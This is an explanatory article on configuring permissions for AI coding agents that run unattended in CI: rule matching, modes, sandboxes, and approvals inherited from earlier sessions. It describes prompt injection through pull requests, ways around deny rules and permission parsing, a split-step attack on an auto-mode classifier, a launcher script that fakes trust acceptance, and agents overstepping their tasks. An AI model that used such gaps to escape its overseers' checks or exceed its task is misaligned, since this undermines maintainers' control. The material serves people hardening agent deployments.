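# Running AI Agents Unattended: Permissions Declared in Advance and Trust Inherited from Earlier Approvals

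## What changes when an agent works with nobody there to approve its actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing files or running commands, to complete a task that a person has set. The model only produces text, so separate software called the harness gives it tools, checks each action it proposes and executes the ones that pass. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses for programming work.

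Many people use these programs at a terminal, where the harness can pause for approval before doing anything risky. The programs also run unattended in nightly scripts, large batches of similar tasks, and continuous integration (CI), the automation that builds, tests or reviews a software project in response to events such as code changes. Nobody can answer a permission request during an unattended run, so the decisions have to be made before it starts. Some may have been written down for that run. Others may be saved on the machine from earlier work, and the run applies them whether or not anyone intended it to.

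### One tool call with a person at the keyboard

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix style errors in her code change, such as bad indentation and unused imports. She opens a terminal in the project's folder, starts the harness and types her request. The harness passes the request to the model together with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its input. Here the tool is the command shell and the input is `npm run lint`, a command that would start the project's style checker but has not run yet.

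The harness then checks the call, in a fixed sequence that Anthropic documents for Claude Code. It first runs any hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session and can block the call. It then looks for a matching deny rule, and after that for a matching ask rule, which forces a request for approval. Next it applies the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much may happen without asking. Finally, it checks the allow rules, each of which names a tool or a command pattern and lets every matching call through. Some calls, such as read-only commands from a built-in list, pass without any rule. If none of these steps settles the matter, the harness asks a person, or a program standing in for one. All of this happens outside the model. Instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts, but Anthropic says explicitly that they don't change what the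 harness allows.

The developer now sees the command and a short description of its purpose. In Anthropic's example, a prompt for running a project's tests, she can choose among four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; yes, and switch to a mode in which a second model does the reviewing; or no. The "don't ask again" answer lets the waiting command run and saves an allow rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, but an approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends.

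If the developer approves, the harness runs the style checker and returns the list of errors to the model, which reads it and proposes an edit. If she refuses, she can give a reason, and the model continues with that reason added to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Anthropic describes a similar session in which the agent repairs failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. GitHub describes the role of its own harness, Copilot CLI, in the same loop as "purely mechanical".

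A person asked to approve an agent's action knows things that no rule contains: what she asked for, whether this command fits it, and whether the files in the folder are her own or came from a stranger. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* calls this kind of step a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. But people click yes out of habit, and interactive sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code now start by default in a mode where a classifier model reviews actions in the person's place. Even then, she is present and can interrupt the agent.

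### The same call in a CI job

Suppose the style-fixing agent now works alone. The project's files and their full history are stored in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub. Each recorded change to the files is a commit. A contributor opens a pull request to propose one or more commits to the maintainers. On a public project, the contributor may have no rights in the repository.

The maintainers have put a workflow file in the repository. It specifies a job and the event that triggers it, in this case the opening of a pull request. A job is a set of steps that all run on the same machine or container, called a runner, which GitHub or the project provides. In this job, one step copies the proposed code onto the runner, and the next starts the agent with the instruction to fix style errors.

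The job needs its own permissions to deliver its fixes. GitHub creates a token at the start of every job. The token works only for the repository that contains the workflow and expires no later than the end of the job. The agent also needs a key for the model provider's service, which the maintainers store as a secret. GitHub's *Secrets* describes a secret as a protected value that a workflow can read only if its file explicitly includes it. GitHub normally withholds secrets from runs triggered by a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. Maintainers can choose a different trigger that supplies them, but 2i2c's *TIL*, a short note on this problem, advises those who do to use only secrets they would be content to see in public.

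The model proposes `npm run lint` as before. The harness goes through the same sequence of rules, but there is no developer to ask at the end. If no rule, hook or mode has approved the call, Claude Code denies it and the run continues, as Anthropic documents for non-interactive use. The model receives a rejection instead of the style checker's output, and typically tries another way or reports that it could not proceed. Maintainers who want their style errors fixed must therefore approve the style checker beforehand, in the workflow file or in a settings file that the run loads.

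The maintainers answer the same question as the developer, but they know much less. She judged one command in a folder she had open, while they judge a pattern, perhaps months ahead, for pull requests that nobody has written yet. Some projects hold the agent's run on each outside contribution until a maintainer releases it. That maintainer decides whether the agent starts but has no say over its individual actions afterward.

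The practice is already common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GitHub's code search returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's ready-made action (a reusable step) for Claude Code, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 that refer to Google's for Gemini CLI. These are counts of files, some of which may be idle or abandoned, but the search also misses private code and workflows that run an agent's command directly. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories by searching for about a thousand AI-assisted actions. It labels these workflows "agentic", but it classed only 160 of the actions as agentic and found no language model in 301. The *GitInject* count is therefore the better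 guide to how many projects have set up a coding agent in CI.

### Trusting a folder, allowing a command, handing over credentials

Before the style-fixing agent can work, people have to settle three separate matters, though they usually call all three "giving the agent permission".

| Decision | What it settles | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a folder | Whether the harness may load and run the project's own settings, hooks and extra tool servers | The person who opens the project | Usually once, at the first interactive session there |
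| Allowing a tool or command | Whether the harness executes a matching call without a question | The person at the prompt, or whoever writes the settings or workflow file | During a session, or before the run |
| Giving the job credentials | What the job can reach and change beyond the runner | The repository's maintainers and administrators | In the workflow file and repository settings; GitHub issues the token as the job starts |

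Gemini CLI asks the user to decide separately whether to trust a folder. It first scans the folder and lists what it finds, including custom commands, hooks and MCP servers (programs that offer an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol). It saves the user's choice in one central file, as Google's *Trusted Folders* explains, and does not ask about that folder again. Claude Code has a similar dialog and a separate approval for a project's MCP servers, but it shows neither in unattended runs.

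None of these decisions implies another. Trusting a folder lets its hooks run, and the allow rules for the model's calls don't apply to them because the harness starts hooks without the model proposing anything. An allow rule for the style checker determines only whether that program can start. What the program can do afterwards depends on the machine and the credentials it can reach. If the job passes it a token that can change the repository, it can change the repository, even if the maintainers didn't intend that when they wrote the rule. For the same reason, an overly broad allow rule does less harm in a job that holds a read-only token.

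Each of these permissions can be declared or inherited. A declared permission is written in the definition of the run that uses it. For example, the workflow file has a line that lets the agent start the style checker, and anyone who reviews the file can see it. An inherited permission is one that somebody granted earlier, elsewhere or for another purpose, and that the run still uses.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces a persistent approval through the source code of Codex. When a user chooses the persistent option at an approval prompt, Codex writes an allow rule to a file in the user's own settings directory. Later sessions load that file in any project, so a matching command runs there without a new prompt. Suppose a developer chose that option for her style checker and now schedules a nightly Codex run over all the projects on her laptop. The run may start any matching command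 in every one of them, although her script does not mention this permission. In Claude Code, a very similar choice would normally have covered only one repository.

One run can inherit a rule declared for another. For example, maintainers may commit a settings file for colleagues working at their terminals, and a CI job that loads the file inherits the permissions it grants. This is reasonable because it avoids repeating the rules in every script, but a reviewer who reads only the script sees only part of what the run is allowed to do.

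### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Computer scientists were working on remembered permissions and unattended jobs half a century ago. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, set out the design principles behind Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT. One is least privilege, under which every program and every privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Saltzer argued that limiting privileges leaves fewer ways for programs to interact by accident and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Under this principle, the style-fixing agent would get the style checker, permission to edit the files in the pull request, and a token that can deliver those edits, but not a general shell or a key for publishing releases.

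Another of Saltzer's principles is that access should be denied by default and granted only by explicit permission. He argued that people notice and report a mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but may not notice one that wrongly grants it. This seems even more true of unattended runs. If an allow rule is missing, the style errors stay unfixed and a maintainer eventually looks into it, whereas an unnecessary allow rule causes no visible problem until something misuses it.

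Saltzer also wanted the system to check every access against current authority, and warned that designers who let it remember earlier decisions must consider how to update them when authority changes. The 1975 version, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017), more bluntly recommends that proposals to save effort by remembering the result of an authority check be "examined skeptically". This advice applies to inherited grants because they are remembered results of earlier checks.

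Multics also had unattended runs, called absentee jobs. Each had to trace back, possibly through a chain of other jobs, to a person who had logged in with a password. The system also labelled each process as interactive or absentee, and access lists could refer to the label, so a file's owner could grant access to a colleague at a terminal but not to that colleague's absentee job. The designers considered letting a file's owner require approval from another logged-in user before each access. They shelved the idea because it needed what Saltzer called an "astonishing" amount of supporting machinery.

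Least privilege limits a program's authority but doesn't settle on whose behalf the program should use it. *The Confused Deputy*, by Hardy, illustrates this problem with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so its debugging output replaced the billing data.

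Each part had worked as designed. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the rights of the user who invoked it, without being able to specify which it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user without rights to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

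The agent in the CI job is in much the same position as the compiler. The maintainers may give it workspace access, the job token and other credentials, but the material it works on comes from whoever opened the pull request. If that person writes a sentence that the model treats as an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection), the agent uses the maintainers' authority on a stranger's behalf. Isbarov and colleagues got at least one serious attack to work against every provider's workflow they tested.

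Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent than to the compiler. In the compiler, one piece of code writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. A model reads the maintainers' instruction and the contributor's text in one stream. The harness can check whether the maintainers allowed `npm run lint`, but the tool call doesn't record whose instruction the model was following.

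## How are permissions declared in advance, and what happens to a request they do not cover?

Before the style-fixing job starts, its maintainers declare rules for particular calls and a mode for the calls that no rule mentions. They can put both in the command that launches the agent or in a settings file that the run loads. Harnesses interpret these declarations in broadly similar ways, but they differ quite a lot in how they handle a request that the declarations don't cover.

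### How a rule matches a call

A rule in Claude Code is the name of a tool, with an optional pattern in parentheses. `Bash`, the name of the shell tool, covers every shell command. `Bash(npm run lint)` covers only that exact command. An asterisk stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git *)` covers every git command.

A space before the asterisk is part of the pattern. `Bash(git diff *)` allows `git diff`, with or without arguments, to display changes to files. Without the space, `Bash(git diff*)` also allows `git diff-index`, as Anthropic warns, because that command begins with the same characters. `git diff-index` only compares files, so this mistake does little harm. The same mistake in `Bash(npm run lint*)` would allow any project script whose name begins with "lint", including one called `lint-and-publish`.

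A permission rule can also allow too little. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a software vendor's guide to these settings, lists `test:unit` as a script that `Bash(npm run test *)` covers. Anthropic's matching rules exclude that script because no space follows `test`. An unattended job that followed this advice could not run its unit tests.

Claude Code does not give a specific rule priority over a broader one. Anthropic explains that if maintainers deny `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, an allow rule for one harmless listing command has no effect. To permit only that command, they have to remove the deny rule, allow the command and choose a mode that refuses the rest. *Stop asking me* (2026) points out that Claude Code also combines allow lists from different settings files, so a short list written for the job does not cancel a broader one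 saved on the machine.

Allow rules match more strictly than deny rules in several places. When one line joins several commands, Claude Code requires permission for every command, and a single denied command blocks the whole line. An allow rule for edits in `src/**` covers only the `src` folder at the top of the working directory, whereas a deny rule with the same pattern covers folders named `src` at any depth. For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, an allow rule must match both the link and its target, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them.

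Copilot CLI has similar rules with a different syntax. GitHub documents the flags `--allow-tool` and `--deny-tool`, which accept `shell(npm test)` for one exact command or `shell(git:*)` for every git subcommand. They can also cover writing to a file, fetching a web address or calling a single tool on an MCP server. The asterisk is more limited than in Claude Code because, in a shell pattern, it can only stand for all the subcommands of a named program.

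### Modes and sandbox presets

A mode sets the baseline that the rules then widen or narrow. Claude Code has five modes that matter for unattended work.

| Baseline | Name in Claude Code | What runs without an allow rule | What happens to other calls when nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Manual (`default` in settings files) | Reading files in the project, and a built-in set of read-only commands | Denied |
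| Automatic file edits | `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and commands such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm` inside the working directory | Denied |
| Deny whatever is not listed | `dontAsk` | The same as Manual | Denied |
| Review by a classifier | `auto` | Reads, and edits in the working directory | A second model decides |
| No checks | `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Denied, in the few cases that would still prompt |

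In a script, Manual and `dontAsk` modes behave almost identically unless a developer has attached a program to answer permission requests in a person's place. In Manual mode, the harness sends an unresolved call to that program, but in `dontAsk` mode it denies the call without sending it. For CI, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends `dontAsk` with an exact list of what is allowed.

Even `dontAsk` mode has had an exception since November 9, 2026. Mods, which are add-on programs for Claude Code, can make their own tool calls without approval in that mode and in unattended runs, according to Anthropic's changelog. Deny rules still apply to those calls.

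Maintainers have good reason to specify the mode in the command, because the default has changed. According to Anthropic's documentation, an unattended run with no specified mode starts in Manual in current versions. Before version 2.1.302, it could start in `auto` if it did not fetch Anthropic's feature flags, for example because someone had turned telemetry off. The same script could therefore have different approvers on two machines.

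In Claude Code, `acceptEdits` allows automatic file edits except to protected paths, such as `.git` and Claude Code's own `.claude` folder. The protected paths do not include `.github`, where a project keeps its GitHub workflow files. An agent sent to fix indentation could therefore rewrite the workflow that publishes releases, at least in the runner's copy of the project.

In Codex, `sandbox_mode` controls what an agent can reach and `approval_policy` controls when it must ask for approval, according to UT Austin's course slides. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, the documentation for unattended runs as of May 2026, says that `codex exec` uses a read-only sandbox by default. Maintainers can choose `workspace-write` to allow edits in the project, or `danger-full-access` for broader access, which OpenAI reserves for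 controlled environments such as an isolated runner.

These presets restrict where a command can take effect, but not which commands the model can run. With `workspace-write`, the model may run the style checker or any other program, as long as the program writes only within the workspace. OpenAI's example of a CI job that repairs failing tests uses this preset, with a prompt that includes an instruction not to refactor unrelated files. The sandbox enforces the limit on location, but nothing outside the model enforces that instruction. Codex's `--ignore-rules` flag makes a run skip saved command rules.

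### When nobody can answer

When Continue, an open-source coding agent, runs unattended, it leaves out every tool that would normally ask for approval, according to Continue's *Headless Mode*. The model therefore can't call those tools and doesn't waste turns on requests that nobody can grant. Maintainers who want edits or shell commands have to restore those tools by name with `--allow`.

Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, leaves the tool available and denies the individual call, as Claude Code does. Kiro's *Headless mode* gives the text of the error, which ends with "Use --trust-all-tools to auto-approve." A maintainer who finds that line in a job's log and follows it will approve every tool to supply one missing permission. Kiro's list of best practices recommends using `--trust-tools` to name only the tools the job needs.

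In Kiro CLI, a tool's name can cover more than it suggests. Since version 3.3.0, trusting `write` by its older name also trusts the tool that deletes files. A trusted tool runs without a prompt on any path that would otherwise trigger one, including paths outside the workspace.

It is less clear how Codex and Copilot CLI handle a request that the declared permissions do not cover. Inventive HQ, a company blog, reports that `codex exec` runs to completion without approval prompts, so the sandbox would have to stop anything beyond the preset. GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI lists a flag, `--no-ask-user`, that prevents the agent from pausing for more input, but does not specify what happens to a tool call that no flag covers. Maintainers would do well to test that case on the version they run.

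Claude Code 2.1.259, released in September 2026, added the option `--permission-prompts none` for runs that have an approver program attached but no one available to answer it. For example, if the style-fixing agent runs at three in the morning inside an application that forwards permission requests to a developer's phone, the run would otherwise wait for her to respond. With this option, the harness still applies the rules, hooks and mode first, then denies any request they leave unresolved instead of sending it to the application. It also removes tools that need a person's answer, such as the one for asking the user a question.

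The harness then sends the model a message stating that nobody can approve the request and that it should not retry. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) reports that until July 2026 the model instead received a generic message that the user did not want to proceed, although no user had considered the matter. The change is an improvement because a model that is told a person rejected its plan may give up on the goal even when another permitted route is open.

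When a run streams its output as JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, each denial appears as a `permission_denied` message. The final result lists all denials under `permission_denials`, which is also useful for later audits. Because the run continues after a denial, a job that checks only the exit status may pass even though the agent could not run the style checker. A later step can read the list and fail the job.

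### Switches that allow everything

Most harnesses also have a switch that permits every uncovered request. It is `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, `--trust-all-tools` in Kiro, `--allow "*"` in Continue, and `--allow-all` or `--yolo` in Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI also accepts an environment variable, `COPILOT_ALLOW_ALL`, so a machine's configuration can give a run full permission without a flag on the command line.

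Even with its switch on, Claude Code obeys deny rules, and an unattended run denies the few calls that would otherwise prompt for approval, such as a recognised attempt to delete the home directory. In Kiro, a hook can still block a call, but the switch automatically approves any hook's request for confirmation. Anthropic advises using its switch only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, and says the switch offers no protection against prompt injection.

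The exceptions also change between versions. Morph reports that a release on November 16, 2026 made some additional tool calls require approval even when Claude Code's checks are off, and that these calls are denied when nobody is there to approve them. An update can therefore remove a permission from a job that depends on having all of them.

### The style-fixing job under three declarations

Suppose the maintainers run the job with Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode, and no saved rules, hooks or mods add anything. They consider three allow lists:

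- **Checker only** has one rule, `Bash(npm run lint)`.
- **Checker and source** adds `Edit(src/**)`, which covers edits to the project's source files.
- **Whole tools** allows `Bash` and `Edit` without any pattern.

The broadest list is realistic. Continue's documentation has an example for almost the same task, fixing the errors that a JavaScript style checker reports. The example allows the agent to write files, edit files and run any shell command.

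| Call that the model proposes | Checker only | Checker and source | Whole tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `src/cart.js` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Run `npm run lint` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit `src/cart.js` | Denied | Runs | Runs |
| Run `npm run lint -- --fix`, so that the checker repairs errors itself | Denied | Denied | Runs |
| Edit `.github/workflows/release.yml`, which publishes releases | Denied | Denied | Runs |
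| Run `git push`, which sends commits to the hosting service | Denied | Denied | Runs |

With the checker-only list, the agent can find every style error but cannot fix any. That would be enough for a job that only posts a report, but this job requires the fixes.

The list with source files is enough. It also blocks the checker's automatic repair, a harmless and sensible call, because a rule without an asterisk matches only one exact command. The agent can make the same repairs by editing the files, though this takes a few more turns. The maintainers could add a rule for the repair command, but the limit to `src` would not apply to it, because Claude Code's edit rules cover only its own editing tools and the file commands it recognises. A separate program can write wherever the machine allows.

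This list deliberately denies `git push`. The agent needs no permission to publish if a later workflow step, which no model controls, collects and delivers its edits. In OpenAI's example, a separate step opens the pull request after the agent has finished and the tests have run again.

Under the whole-tools list, all six calls run, including the edit to the release workflow. If the job's token can write to the repository, the push may also succeed. Testing may not reveal any of this, because the agent usually fixes the style errors and stops.

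### Why a text rule is a weak limit, and what a sandbox adds

The maintainers might keep the whole-tools list and add a deny rule for `git push`. The rule would block the command as a model usually writes it, but Anthropic's documentation says it does not match if an option comes before the word `push`. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

A command spelled in an unexpected way may not match the rule meant to cover it. If it doesn't match an allow rule in `dontAsk` mode, the harness refuses the call and the job loses something useful. If the rule it fails to match is a deny rule, a broad allow rule can still let the call run. Allowing only a short list of commands is therefore much safer than allowing the whole shell with exceptions.

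Even an exact allow rule checks only the text of a command. `npm run lint` runs whatever the project's files currently define as "lint", and in a job that checks out a pull request, the contributor may have changed that definition. Some programs are made to start other programs, such as devbox, a tool for setting up development environments. The rule `Bash(devbox run *)` therefore permits any command after `run`. The harness also has to parse a command exactly as the shell will. Morph lists a flaw, fixed on November 6, 2026, in which a crafted prefix could hide part of a command from Claude Code's permission checks.

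A sandbox restricts a command without having to interpret it. According to the University of Vermont's guidance for its staff and students, Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox on shell commands and everything they start. If someone has replaced the style checker with a hostile program, the allow rule will let it start, but the sandbox can still keep it from writing outside the project or contacting a server that the maintainers have not listed.

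Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but the harness's own file tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside it. Morph warns that the sandbox's default settings let commands read stored cloud credentials and login keys, though maintainers can block access to those files. A sandboxed program can also damage the project itself, since it needs write access there to be useful.

Turning on the sandbox can also loosen the permission rules. By default, Claude Code runs most sandboxed shell commands without approval, on the reasoning that the sandbox makes approval unnecessary. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent can by default retry it outside, and a broad allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. A stricter setting disables these retries.

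An unattended run also needs a policy for when the sandbox fails to start. By default, Kiro prints a warning and continues without protection. If the command includes `--sandbox`, Kiro instead exits before the task begins. A person at a terminal might notice the warning, but it could easily go unread in a nightly job's log, so scripts that rely on the sandbox should include the flag.

### A model as the approver

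A list suits the style-fixing job because the maintainers know which commands it needs. They could not write nearly as good a list for an agent that has to upgrade a library and repair whatever breaks. For such work, Claude Code offers auto mode, in which the classifier decides which actions to allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presents it as a safer alternative to skipping all checks, which some developers were doing to leave long tasks unattended.

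Allow and deny rules still settle most calls they match, and reads and ordinary edits inside the working directory pass without review. The classifier reviews most of the rest. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(*)`, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including running downloaded code, deploying to production and merging a pull request that no human has approved. If the classifier returns no decision, the action does not run.

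When Claude Code itself sends the review request, it includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. It leaves out the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a source file or web page cannot reach the classifier directly. But CLAUDE.md is also a project file, so if a job loads an outside contributor's version, that person's text could reach the classifier.

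One argument for using a classifier is that people review permission requests poorly. Morph cites an Anthropic engineering post of March 2026 as reporting that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were surely correct, but the figure is also consistent with users clicking yes out of habit. Fatigue does not affect a classifier, which can also use context that matching text patterns would miss. For example, the same delete command may be right for a folder the agent created a minute ago but disastrous for one that holds someone's unfinished work.

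However, Morph, citing the same Anthropic post, reports that the full system missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Those agents went too far on their own, so the figure is little guide to how the classifier performs against a deliberate attacker. Morph also reports a test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who divided an attack into harmless-looking steps and got an auto-mode session to run a remote program in up to 80% of runs. He ran each variant only five times, so the top figure means four successes out of five. That shows the attack can work, but five runs are too few to estimate how often. Anthropic closed his report and described auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

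Some protections of auto mode also depend on someone being there. In a terminal, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and the permission prompts return. In an unattended run with no approver program, nothing can answer those prompts, so the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working and can keep trying other approaches. A terminal session also asks before the agent's file tools first read something outside the project, while an unattended run in auto mode allows the read without asking.

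Maintainers also cannot review a classifier's decisions in advance. They can read `Bash(npm run lint)` in a workflow file and work out what it permits, but the classifier's decision on each call depends on the conversation before it. For fixing style errors, a classifier would mostly add permissions the job doesn't need. Two allow rules already cover the work, and the classifier's default policy lets an agent push to ordinary branches of its own repository, including the main one. If maintainers need a classifier for an open-ended task, they can add deny rules that apply before it and run the shell commands it approves in a sandbox.

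## Which earlier decisions does an unattended run inherit?

The two allow rules written for the style-fixing job are its complete allow list only if the machine has no others saved. `dontAsk` mode denies whatever isn't listed, but Claude Code builds the list from several files as well as the command that starts the run. If a developer told Claude Code months earlier, for another purpose, to stop prompting her about `git push`, and the job runs in her copy of the project, the job can push. The mode is working correctly, because her earlier approval added `git push` to the list.

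A run can also inherit things that aren't allow rules. Anthropic documents the locations for Claude Code in most detail.

| What carries over | Where Claude Code keeps it | Who decided | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't ask again" rules | `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally at the repository's root | The person at the prompt | When someone removes the rule |
| Folder trust | `~/.claude.json`, under the folder's path | The person who opened the project, or a script | No expiry documented |
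| Project settings and MCP servers | `.claude/settings.json` and `.mcp.json`, committed with the code | Whoever can get a change into the project | When someone changes the file |
| Personal allow rules, hooks and plugins | `~/.claude/settings.json` | The owner of the account on that machine | When the owner removes them |
| Personal MCP servers | `~/.claude.json` | The same person | When the owner removes them |
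| Earlier conversations | `~/.claude/projects/` | Whoever ran the session | After a retention period |
| Login to the model provider | The macOS Keychain, or a file on Linux and Windows | Whoever logged in | Depends on the credential |

The run's output shows only part of what the run inherits. When Claude Code streams its output as JSON, an early event lists the model, tools, MCP servers and plugins. Anthropic's guide doesn't mention allow rules or folder trust in its description of that event. The stream reports denied calls, but the guide describes no equivalent message for calls allowed by an old rule.

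### Saved approvals

If a developer chooses "don't ask again" at a prompt for a line that joins several commands, Claude Code saves up to five rules, one for each part that needs approval. Anthropic describes these approvals as permanent. They also apply in worktrees, which are extra working copies of the same repository.

Claude Code adds the file of saved rules to the developer's global gitignore, so the rules stay out of her commits and colleagues who review the project don't see them. In the VS Code extension, she can choose which file a rule is saved to. If she chooses the project's shared settings, her answer to one prompt can become a permission for the whole team.

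In Codex, both users and projects can supply rules files, and `--ignore-rules` skips both. For Copilot CLI, GitHub's reference for scripted use covers permissions given by flags and environment variables, but not whether a script also inherits approvals from earlier interactive sessions. Google's *Trusted Folders* doesn't describe saved approvals for individual commands in Gemini CLI, but it does say that distrusting a folder turns off automatic approval there, even if the user has enabled it globally.

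### Folder trust, including trust that nobody gave

Claude Code records trust for a whole repository, excluding any repositories nested inside it. If someone starts it in their home directory, trust lasts only for that session, so one approval doesn't permanently cover all their files there.

An unattended run can't show a prompt to trust the folder, so the allow rules in the project's committed settings apply only if trust was already recorded. Anthropic says that without that record, Claude Code skips those rules and prints a warning. Committed deny and ask rules apply either way because they only restrict what Claude Code can do. The developer's own saved rules don't need a trust record, provided git isn't tracking the file that holds them. The project's hooks and MCP servers can start in an unattended run even if nobody has trusted the folder.

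Gemini CLI's folder trust is off by default, according to Google. Once a user turns it on, the dialog also offers to trust the parent folder, including every subfolder. Someone who accepts this for her projects directory also trusts any repository she later downloads there. Google mentions no expiry for this trust. The environment variable `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` grants trust for only one session, but if an administrator sets it for a whole machine, every session on that machine is trusted.

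Vaughan (2026) writes in *Before the First Prompt* that Codex loads a trusted project's configuration file, hooks, MCP server definitions and plugin manifests. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated that some of these can start programs before the user types anything.

Scripts can write trust records too. Vellum, a software vendor, publishes a guide to running Claude Code in containers, where a first-run question can leave a job hanging because nobody is there to answer it. The guide's launcher script takes a folder path, marks that folder's trust dialog as accepted in `~/.claude.json`, and starts an interactive session with permission checks off. Claude Code still shows a warning about that mode, so the script detects the warning on screen and sends the keystrokes to accept it.

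The dialog would have listed the allow rules and extra directories that the project was about to gain. With the launcher, the file records an acceptance even though nobody saw that list. If a team runs such a launcher while building a container image, every container made from the image starts with the same record. The record identifies the project by its path, so it can also match a different repository that someone later places there.

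Anthropic documents how to set this value by hand, which is reasonable if a maintainer has read the project's settings and decided to trust them. But the stored value is `true` whether someone made that decision or just needed to get a stuck container running, so anyone who finds it later can't tell which happened.

### The developer's own tools

By default, an unattended run of Claude Code loads the hooks, plugins and MCP servers that an interactive session would load in the same place. Some of these can widen permissions without adding an allow rule. For example, a hook that runs before tool calls can approve them, so a hook that a developer wrote to save herself some prompts also approves calls in her nightly job. Deny rules still override the hook's approval.

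Calls to an MCP server's tools still need permission. Anthropic warns that reviewing `.mcp.json` doesn't reveal every server a session can load, since others come from personal configuration and plugins. The `--strict-mcp-config` flag limits a run to the servers specified in its command, except that organisation-managed servers get special handling.

These tools are easier to see than allow rules. The early event in the JSON stream lists the plugins and servers. The stream always includes hooks that run at the start of a session, but most other hook events appear only if the script adds `--include-hook-events`.

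### How the settings combine

Claude Code has two ways of combining settings files. For a setting with a single value, it uses the value from the highest source that provides one:

1. Settings managed by the organisation
2. Settings passed on the command line with `--settings`
3. The developer's local file for the project
4. The project's shared file
5. The developer's user file

Claude Code combines the entries from every source for most lists, including `permissions.allow`, and a deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other. Organisations can set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` to make their managed settings the only settings source of permission rules.

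The permission mode has a single value, and a script that doesn't specify one can inherit it from a settings file. Claude Code doesn't accept `auto` or `bypassPermissions` from either project file, and Anthropic advises putting an `auto` default in the user file instead. A developer's personal default can then determine how much her nightly script is allowed to do. *Stop asking me* notes that in a terminal session, the shared project's default overrides a `dontAsk` default in the user file, so a developer's cautious choice may also not take effect. Passing the mode as a flag avoids both problems.

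If a settings file isn't valid JSON, an interactive session opens a dialog about it, but an unattended run normally skips the file and continues. If the skipped file held the deny rules, the run loses them but keeps the allow rules from the other files. Anthropic recommends running `claude doctor` afterwards to see what Claude Code rejected.

The guides for the other harnesses explain less about precedence.

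| Harness | What its guide says about combining settings | What the guide leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | A run can skip the user's configuration file with `--ignore-user-config`, and saved rules with `--ignore-rules` | Which source wins when user, project and organisation settings conflict |
| Gemini CLI | A trusted project's settings can override the user's global ones; Gemini CLI ignores them in an untrusted folder | Where organisation settings rank, and whether lists combine |
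| Copilot CLI | An order of precedence for choosing the model and for authentication tokens | How saved permissions combine, if at all |

Google's dialog flags project settings that approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. An unattended run shows no dialog, so the warning helps only if somebody opened the project interactively first.

### Resumed sessions

A script can continue an earlier conversation, so in a two-stage job, such as a review followed by repairs, the agent doesn't have to read every file again. Claude Code can find a session by its ID in any project on the machine, while `--continue` takes the most recent conversation in the current directory. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify.

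Agent Workspace, summarising an analysis of Claude Code's architecture, says that, by design, resuming a session never restores its permissions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, Claude Code usually restores the session's earlier permission mode when a person resumes it from a terminal without the flag for unattended runs.

Resuming a session can also remove a restriction. A session started with a named agent (a saved configuration with its own tool limits) normally keeps those limits when it resumes. If Claude Code can't find the configuration, it shows a warning and continues with the default tools. A script that depends on the limits should state them again when it resumes the session.

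A resumed conversation keeps its earlier context even when no permissions carry over. Suppose a developer wrote "push it when the tests pass" on Monday, and a script resumes that conversation on Thursday. Her message doesn't add an allow rule, but the model can still act on it. In auto mode, the message may have more influence because the classifier reads it too.

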